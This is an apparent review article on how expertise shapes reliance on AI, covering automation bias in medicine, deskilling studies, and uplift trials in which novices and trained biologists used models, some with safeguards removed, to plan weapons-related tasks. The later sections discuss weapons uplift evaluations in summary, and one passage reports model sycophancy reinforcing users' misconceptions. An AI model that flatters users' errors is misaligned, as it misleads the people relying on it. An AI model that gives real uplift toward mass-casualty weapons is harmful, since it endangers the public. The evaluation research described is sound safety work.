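Medicine has the clearest comparisons by experience, because hospitals have ready-made groups of junior and senior staff who do the same work. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

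| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These figures are more favorable to expertise than the tutoring study's. The most experienced readers rated more than twice as many images correctly as the juniors when the advice was wrong, and did no worse when it was right. But they still misrated more than half of the images that came with a false suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues invented the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, and a real product might mislead them more or less often.

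In another study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), with and without AI markings. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The false alarms therefore had no visible effect on the most experienced readers, but the groups were tiny, and ignoring a false alarm is a different skill from noticing something the AI has missed.

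A chatbot's advice may be harder to resist than a mark on a scan, because it comes with a fluent explanation. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted serious errors into the other group's. About 70% of participants consulted the model. The healthcare newsletter AI-Rx reports that the average diagnostic score was 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 14 percentage points lower with flawed ones.

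Neither medical qualifications nor a course on AI was enough to protect these doctors from bad AI advice. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether they would have done better without AI. A simulation with 223 health professionals suggests that they might have. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but incorrect advice lowered accuracy to well below the participants' baseline. The same review reports that junior trainees and people outside the relevant specialty agree with wrong output more often.

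Warnings may not help much either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. The trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* enrolled 72 AI-trained physicians to test another remedy, a nudge meant to make them match their scrutiny of a recommendation to its likely accuracy.

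The medical results support the claim that experts catch more errors. They give much less support for removing safeguards against error for experts, because a very experienced radiologist who is misled half the time can still benefit from a warning.

### Why training helps at all

Experts' most obvious advantage is that they can check the model's answer against their own knowledge. When the quiz teams chose between conflicting answers based on their own knowledge, they were right 91% of the time. They were right 55% of the time when they went by the AI's stated confidence, which they rarely did. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of knowledge a little, because teams presumably relied on it when they had some.

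An expert can also sense that an answer is implausible without knowing the right one. Anyone who has tried to predict which employees will resign knows that it is hard, and should be suspicious of a model that does it almost perfectly. People without that background have to judge an answer by how it looks. Gor and colleagues found that even the experienced quiz players did this to some extent, favouring explanations that contained quotations or echoed the wording of the question, although neither was a good sign that the answer was right.

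Skilled users also ask better follow-up questions. Ma and colleagues saw experts break the task into parts, question the agent's assumptions and change its method, while novices more often pasted in the whole brief and skimmed the result. Some novices asked the agent to check its own work. One had agents critique each other, and another asked whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both handed in complete work without finding the flaw.

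Models tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. An (2025) argues in *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* that this widens the gap between experts and novices. An expert's objection to an answer is usually sound, so the result improves when the model defers to it. But when a novice objects because of a misconception, the model may repeat the misconception with more confidence. An's own evidence comes from informal observations of 10 to 20 colleagues at a software company, and nobody has yet tested the hypothesis properly.

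Experts can hold misconceptions too. The quiz teams were most stubborn when an AI happened to share their mistake, and a sycophantic model would share its users' mistakes much more often. It might therefore harm experts most when they are confident and wrong.

A habit of checking does not guarantee better performance. Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, tracked the eye movements of 13 people in a simulated rescue game. The participants they classed as experts kept scanning the scene while an AI guided them, and the rest followed the guidance more passively. But the classification was based on tests of attention, not training in rescue work, and the expert group did not perform significantly better.

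### Where the advantage shrinks

Checking takes time that people at work often don't have. In the study by Ma and colleagues, participants who understood their own work well finished 30% of what the brief required in half an hour, while the others finished 76%. One expert, who said he usually worked this way, handed the job to several AI agents, chose not to look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before he could review the result, so his training could not help him find errors in it. Employers who judge staff by how much they finish will encourage them to skip checking.

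Explanations may slow down checking, although they are meant to speed it up. In the tutoring experiment, people took about six seconds to make a judgement when they saw only the AI's verdict, and ten to twelve when they also saw an explanation. The explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. Written explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's suggestions, including wrong ones.

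People also miss some errors even when they have time to read. Ma and colleagues gave the same 20 professionals a finished analysis to review without AI. Most of them spotted mistakes that were visible in the text. Nobody noticed that a written conclusion did not match the near-zero results it described, because finding that error required checking the claim against the numbers.

Expertise is also narrower than job titles suggest. One of the videos in the EduPanel study placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI pointed out the error, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one admitted to lacking the knowledge to judge it. The raters were experienced teachers, but judging this video required knowledge of biology. Doctors face the same problem with conditions they seldom see. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare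 Hematologic Diseases*, biased responses from the model often left physicians' answers unchanged or made them worse, and showing physicians the model's reasoning did not correct this.

The last limit on experts' ability to catch errors is that the models themselves are improving. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on written cases with or without a language model. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. A doctor who overruled the model on these cases would often have replaced a better answer with a worse one, and models have improved a great deal since 2024.

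People also rely on a tool more when they see it fail less. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool that failed at one, three or five of ten diagrams, then let them bid for the chance to use it. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. The researchers did not compare skill levels, but an expert who almost never sees mistakes has the same reason as anyone else to stop checking for them, even before any loss of skill from relying on the tool.

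An expert's objections are also less informative when errors are rare. Suppose the EduPanel raters still caught 44% of errors and objected to 10% of sound output, but the AI was wrong only 5% of the time. In every 100 outputs, they would catch about two of the five errors and object to nine or ten sound answers, so roughly four in five of their objections would be mistaken. If they discarded every answer they objected to, their review would reduce harm only if an accepted error did more than about four times as much damage as a discarded good answer.

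## Whether AI use erodes the skill needed to check it

An expert's ability to catch a model's errors protects people only while she has it and uses it. Working with AI could weaken that protection in three ways. She may lose a skill she once had, which researchers call deskilling. She may never acquire a skill, because the model does the work she would have learned from. Or she may keep the skill but stop using it when a tool seems to be checking for errors already.

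The three are easy to confuse because in each case she accepts a bad answer. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it discusses, because earlier assessments showed that the person was competent. But a hospital will see the decline only if it still measures how its doctors perform without AI.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

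Colonoscopy is well suited to studying deskilling because hospitals already count what each doctor finds. The doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

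The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

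This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its national screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether doctors rushed.

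The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, a change small enough to be chance. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they started highest, but those autumn starting rates may have been unusually high by chance.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises another objection, that two secondary measures did not significantly decline. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, about the same proportion as the main result, and narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is weak evidence against deskilling. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, which is stronger evidence against it.

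Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that their habits had changed. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggested that relying on AI left doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov argued that doctors who use these tools look for the AI's markings instead of searching for polyps, and cited an experiment in which the AI reduced how far doctors' eyes travelled across the image. If these explanations are right, the doctors still have the skill but don't fully use it, and patients examined without AI would still get a worse examination.

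### Longer studies that found no loss

Two longer studies of colonoscopy did not find a decline. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

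| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards. The inexperienced doctors appeared to improve, largely because the three with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in the last phase. The improvement disappeared once the researchers accounted for who had done each examination, so these doctors showed no measurable learning from the tool. The result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the study could have missed a fall almost as large as the Polish one.

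Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped and may have recovered any skill they had lost. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the tool, since their results were no better with it.

Timing does not easily explain the result of the second study. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a single centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms, so doctors worked with and without AI over the same period, as in Poland. Unaided detection did not decline across 4,712 examinations, which were performed by 53 doctors according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who started with high detection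 rates improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors also learn over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

The evidence that AI has made experienced doctors less capable is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the medical literature, found direct evidence only in the Polish study. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports that staff who plan radiotherapy became worse at manual planning and at checking plans, but it relies on their own accounts and an informal exercise with a couple of them.

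Skills fade when people stop using them for long enough. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied for more than ten years on an automated system that did not use AI. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In their reply to a letter about their study (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori give the example of pilots, whose manual flying has suffered from heavy automation. Nobody knows how long a doctor or an engineer would have to use AI before their skills faded in the same way.

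### Skills that people never learn

There is stronger evidence that people learn less when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on how the library worked, what pieces of code did, and why some code failed.

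Programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill needed to check a model's code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that programmers without AI learned more because they encountered and had to fix more errors.

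More than half of the participants had written code for at least seven years, and the AI group scored lower on average at every level of experience. Experts in a fast-changing field have to keep learning, so using AI could cause them to fall behind even if they forget nothing.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Seven participants who wrote the code themselves and asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions.

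Studies of students have found similar results. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted use of a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found significant learning gains in programming courses only where students could use AI during the test.

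Some of the apparent loss of skill may be a loss of effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had adults solve fraction problems with or without AI, then removed the AI without warning. In their second experiment, which corrected a flaw in how the first excluded participants, the AI group solved 71% of the last three problems and the control group solved 77%. The session took about 15 minutes, too little time to forget how fractions work. Participants knew their pay didn't depend on right answers, so those who had grown used to instant solutions may have tried less hard.

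Not every study finds harm. *When AI performs, what remains?* also reports that customer-support agents kept part of their productivity gains when their AI system went down, so they had presumably learned something from it. In law, four University of Minnesota professors ran a trial with about 100 students. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and the other only for a final edit, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with one of the professors, reports that students who used AI to pull together legal materials later applied the rules better without it, because they understood them better. But the later task used the same rules, so it doesn't show whether these students could work out an unfamiliar area of law unaided. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) also cautions that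 the effects of sustained use are still unknown.

The work closest to this question is a study by Rani and colleagues, described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), in which people verified claims with AI help over several weeks. They did better with the AI, but their accuracy before getting help in each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items right after using the AI declined from week to week. The study had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, so fatigue or harder items could be responsible.

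### Better results with AI and worse skill without it

The best evidence in favour of AI-assisted experts comes from breast screening. Gommers and colleagues (*The Lancet*, January 2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

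These figures describe radiologists and AI together, and they don't reveal how well the same radiologists would read without it. The share of cancers that the pair finds is

$$T = d + (1-d)\,m$$

where *d* is the share the AI flags and *m* is the share of the AI's misses that the radiologist catches, assuming she accepts every correct flag. Take a radiologist who would find 74 of 100 cancers alone, working with an AI that flags 70. If she catches half of the 30 it misses, the two of them find 85. If years of reliance then reduce her catch to a fifth of those misses, they find 76, which is still more than she found alone at her best. The hospital's figures would show that AI had helped, and they would be right. But 24 cancers would now get past both of them, compared with 15 before her skill declined, and her work on a day without AI would be worse than it used to be.

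In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the AI arrived. During the three months after it arrived, the same doctors found them in 22.4% of examinations without it and 25.3% with it. The AI seems helpful if only the later rates are compared, but the rate with it was still below the earlier unaided rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may exaggerate AI's benefit in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group have also been working with AI.

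Deskilling therefore does not necessarily raise overall error risk. If the model is good enough, patients are better off with an AI and a doctor whose skills have declined slightly than with a fully skilled doctor working alone. The lost skill matters when the model fails, which is when a company that trusts experts to catch errors relies on them.

### Why a credential would need renewing

If AI use erodes the skills that a licence or degree certified, a company that drops its warnings for credentialed users would need to retest those users periodically. Newer credentials could also be weaker evidence of skill if students use AI in place of some of the learning.

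Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with AI and without it as separate indicators. An unaided exam would reveal that someone had lost a skill or never learned it, but it could miss that they had stopped using it, because people pay attention in exams. Planting known errors in their ordinary work would detect all three problems, and would measure what the employer cares about, which is whether they catch errors on the job.

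Routine records are a poor substitute because one person's results vary so much by chance. A hospital would need roughly 800 unaided examinations from before the change and 800 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in a single doctor, at the usual level of statistical significance. Budzyń and colleagues had only 1,443 unaided examinations for all 19 doctors.

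Another weakness of online tests is that participants may use AI when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the second, despite explicit warnings. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another platform and recording participants' screens. An unsupervised retest of a user's skill would partly measure the performance of the user's AI model.

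Nobody can yet say how often users' skills should be retested. The Polish result would suggest every few months, but the Norwegian and Japanese-registered studies suggest that there may be little loss of skill to detect. The need for retesting also depends on what the credential is for. A company that omits warnings because a user can spot mistakes needs her skills to be current, but a company that uses the credential as a sign that she has a legitimate reason to ask about pathogens does not.

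### Remedies and how well they work

Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies: "There is no established solution against deskilling right now."

The obvious remedy is regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and Levartovsky and Kopylov propose the same for trainees. But in the Polish study, doctors did nearly half their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided results still fell, which gives some reason to doubt that such practice would work. Those examinations were part of ordinary working days, with no feedback on what the doctors had missed, so deliberate practice might do better.

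Planted errors can be used for training as well as testing. In *How AI Changes the Apprenticeship Path*, the patent law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner describes a tool that gives trainees source documents and AI-written drafts with deliberate flaws to find. This exercises the skill needed to check AI work, and it would help people who never learned to check as well as those who have become rusty. The firm explains the method, but showing that it works would require comparing trainees who used the tool with trainees who learned in the usual way.

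A third approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Teachers who did this in the EduPanel experiment seldom changed their ratings to match planted errors, which suggests that committing first limits over-reliance at the time. The experiment did not test whether it preserves skill over months. It also doesn't suit every tool, since an endoscopist sees the AI's marks while she is still searching. And in the Minnesota trial, students who had AI from the start later did better than those who brought it in at the end.

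Changing how people ask for help has the best experimental support. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fractions with an AI assistant that gave full solutions only on request. Some participants saw regular feedback on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. This feedback roughly halved the odds that they would request a full solution and raised their odds of success on a later test without AI by about 50%. Awarding more points for work done with less help changed neither outcome. In the high-school experiment, a tutor designed to guide students through problems largely avoided the harm that unrestricted help had caused, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*.

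These experiments involved people practising school mathematics over short periods, so they are evidence about acquiring a skill. A surgeon or security engineer trying to keep a skill may respond differently, particularly if their employer rewards speed.

### Whether attackers would lose skill too

If AI use erodes skill in honest experts, it might do the same to dangerous ones. This is conjecture, since no study appears to have tested it. An attacker who hands most of her work to a model could get worse at noticing its mistakes and recovering from failed steps. Someone who relies on AI from the start might never develop those abilities. Both would depend more on the model, so a refusal or a closed account would disrupt their work more.

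Attackers' loss of skill may not reduce misuse. An attacker can run a downloadable model that no company can withdraw. She may also be more capable with AI than she was without it, as the Swedish radiologists were, so her lost skill would protect people only when the model failed or refused. Defenders would be losing practice as well.

Deskilling could also distort measurements of uplift. If experts who use AI every day get worse at working without it, their measured uplift grows even if they are no more dangerous with the model than before.

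## Who gains more in biology and other mass-casualty fields, novices or experts

Hardly any trials in biology, chemistry, or the radiological and nuclear fields have measured how much AI helps experts and novices on the same task. Most recruited only novices. A few, mainly run by Anthropic, recruited people with doctorates but gave them different tasks, so the two groups' results can't be compared directly.

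### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial gives some people a model and others only ordinary tools, then compares how well they do the same task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the most careful public example, Active Site's laboratory trial with 153 novices.

Active Site advertised for participants around Boston. About four in five of those it accepted were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field. Many of these novices therefore knew some biology from books and lectures but had almost no lab experience.

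All 153 participants took a four-hour course on using language models. A program then randomly assigned 77 of them to work with AI and 76 to work without it. The group without AI could search the web, watch videos and read textbooks and forums, but the researchers blocked AI tools and messaging apps. The AI group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

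Whether novices or experts gain more can depend on the baseline. Anthropic, for example, measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. This captures everything AI has added since then, but not what a new model adds beyond the models an attacker could already use.

Active Site's participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless material and had no teacher or written instructions. The researchers announced in advance that their main measure would be how many people finished the three core tasks. Two couriers collected and shuffled the samples so that the staff who tested them did not know who had used AI.

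In many other trials, participants write a plan instead, and experts mark it against a list of criteria. Blind marking matters just as much there, but the mark is still an opinion about whether the plan would work, because nobody can safely or ethically carry it out.

The last step is to compare success rates. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%):

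$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

The ratio is below 1, which means the AI group did slightly worse, but nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

### Novices in the laboratory

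Active Site had expected many more people to succeed, planning for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85% probability that AI helped at all. For the core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, which would mean about two more successes per 100 novices than the internet group's 6.6%.

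AI seems to have helped people get started. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of its members managed to keep human cells growing, compared with 55% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. On another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group sent in their first orders sooner but got them right about as often as the internet group, presumably because they could not tell good advice from bad. Such mistakes waste honest beginners' time but could also stop malicious ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

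Active Site also checked whether AI helped the more experienced novices more. On the one task with enough successes to test this, neither experience in biology nor experience with language models made a detectable difference. But 84% of the participants scored in the bottom third of the biology experience scale, so the result is weak evidence about experts.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked at a lab bench tried to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. On the first attempt, one of the five people with only the internet succeeded, compared with three of the five who also had OpenAI's o1. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still lead by at least this much about a quarter of the time by chance. The researchers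 also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the success rates hard to interpret. They report that three of the five people in the internet group had succeeded after a second attempt, but their account of who succeeded adds up to two.

### Novices on paper and at a computer

Novices gain much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

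Novices with AI help also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. On a virology test, for instance, assisted novices scored 28% and experts 22%. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The comparison shows how high novices can score with help, but it doesn't show that they gain more than experts, because nobody measured how much the same help would have raised the experts' scores.

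Experts might well have had something to gain, since Anthropic reports that its Claude models went from scoring below specialists on the virology test to scoring comfortably above them within a year.

Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Beginners' own judgement mostly lowers their scores on tests like these, but in a lab they also have to carry out the model's advice.

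Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading answers might deter misuse better than refusals, since a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Nearly 90% of their assisted participants gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. But misleading answers would work best on beginners, who are least able to spot them, and worst on the skilled attackers who could do the most with a correct answer. They would also mislead any honest beginner the system mistook for an attacker, so a company that used them would reduce misuse risk but increase error risk.

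AI companies' own trials with novices have been small. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven leading companies, Anthropic, with running a human uplift trial by July 2025. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, according to a table of earlier trials compiled by Gupta and colleagues. A plan can score much higher and still contain an error that would ruin it, so these participants weren't necessarily 2.53 times as likely to succeed.

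Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a much larger study, in which 527 people with little training wrote attack plans in one of four fields. One group wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next day. A second group used no AI, and a third used it throughout. This let the researchers measure how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and improve an existing one. At least two technical specialists and two specialists in terrorism, crime or security marked each plan without knowing whether its author had used AI.

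The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological field met all three criteria, and biology showed the least cause for concern. In chemistry, the model helped people revise the practical side of their plans but made no detectable difference to the science. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, the radiological result also fell below the threshold.

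This is a strict test, so a field could fail it even if the model helped somewhat. The study also shows that the quality of a model's answers can be a poor guide to how much it helps people. In chemistry, specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the cases they assessed, yet people with the model did not produce materially better plans than people with a search engine.

### Trained people in the early trials

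The closest thing so far to a direct comparison of novices and experts is a 2024 OpenAI study that gave the same planning tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It also improved the completeness of the experts' answers about twice as much as the students'.

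The experts' larger gain in accuracy fits the idea that AI amplifies skill, but neither group's gain was statistically significant, and the difference between the gains is even more uncertain. Amazon's rule would require a gain of a full point on such a scale, so even the experts' gain would have been too small to count. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models.

The American research organisation RAND published a similar trial the same year. Gupta and colleagues report that RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The teams were of several types, but there were too few to compare results by skill. The trial used models from summer 2023.

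### Doctorates and recent models

Since then, the most informative tests of trained people have appeared in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. The method was already published, so they did not have to invent anything. Graders checked each protocol at 18 points where a mistake would guarantee failure.

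Twelve biologists using Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed averaged 4.3 fatal mistakes and produced significantly better protocols than six who had only the internet. Ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. In an earlier trial, ten who used the still older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Opus 4.6 probably didn't make biologists worse, so the rise from 5.6 to 6.6 shows how much results can vary between groups this small, though the two trials also ran over different numbers of days.

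Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two fatal mistakes. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 fatal mistakes when it worked without a biologist, so guidance from a trained person brought no visible benefit in the written protocols. That counts against the idea that experts gain more because they know how to get better answers from a model.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists in virology, weapons defence and related fields to test the model. The typical specialist said it saved meaningful time. Several said it helped most with subjects they knew least about, though one warned that this might partly reflect how hard it is to spot errors outside one's own field. If so, people may overestimate uplift in areas where they can't check the answers.

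### Generalists against specialists

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 contains evidence on both sides. In chemistry, the model gave more capable help to people with more scientific expertise and more skill at drawing out its abilities. But it also gave significant help to chemists with doctorates who were not weapons specialists. Seven such chemists worked with the model, and three worked with only the internet.

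An exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease suggested that specialist knowledge mattered less. Three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists each worked with a partner skilled in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would normally take 40 to 95 working days. Two of the generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

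Six teams are weak evidence for that conclusion. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The exercise also had no teams working without AI, so it could not show that specialists would have won without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with five teams and Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. The graders still could not reliably tell specialist submissions from generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

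The two exercises suggest that a model can close much of the gap between one kind of trained biologist and another. Every generalist had a doctorate, so the results do not show novices overtaking experts. They fit the suggestion by Chan and colleagues that people from a neighbouring field could use AI to fill a gap in their knowledge. They also mean that more people could benefit than there are specialists in any one dangerous subject.

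In the September exercise, the specialists still contributed by noticing a trade-off the model had not mentioned between two parts of a design. In separate tests, Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

### When a better plan helps an expert more

Catching errors may therefore be a large part of what makes AI useful to a skilled attacker. Suppose a plan contains *k* fatal errors and its user finds and repairs each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that the plan ends up sound is

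$$P = q^k$$

Take a beginner who repairs 30% of fatal errors and a skilled user who repairs 90%. These rates are invented, but they show how the gains can shift as models improve:

| Fatal errors in the plan | Beginner | Skilled user |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.02% | 48% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 66% |
| 2 | 9% | 81% |
| 1 | 30% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a plan made with ordinary tools has seven fatal errors. A model that reduces them to four raises a skilled user's chance of success by 18 percentage points and a beginner's by less than one, even though the beginner's chance grows 37-fold. The skilled user still gains more if the model leaves only one error, and the beginner gains more only if it removes all seven.

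This supports the argument that experts become dangerous first, but it also shows that their ability to check a model's answers would stop being an advantage if the model became reliable enough to need no checking. Beginners could then quickly catch up in planning, but they would still have to carry out the plan in the lab, which Active Site's participants found very hard.

The calculation assumes that both people start with equally bad plans. A specialist who would have made only one error without AI starts at 90% and can gain at most ten points. The largest gains would then go to people who are good at spotting errors but would still make several in their own plans, such as a biologist working outside her speciality.

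### The case for leaving skilled people out

Gupta and colleagues assume that skilled people could already attack without help, so they argue that including them in Amazon's study would have mixed up existing ability with help from AI and exaggerated AI's effect. They add that the question in most safety frameworks is whether a model "newly enables" people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, which a study of experts would not answer.

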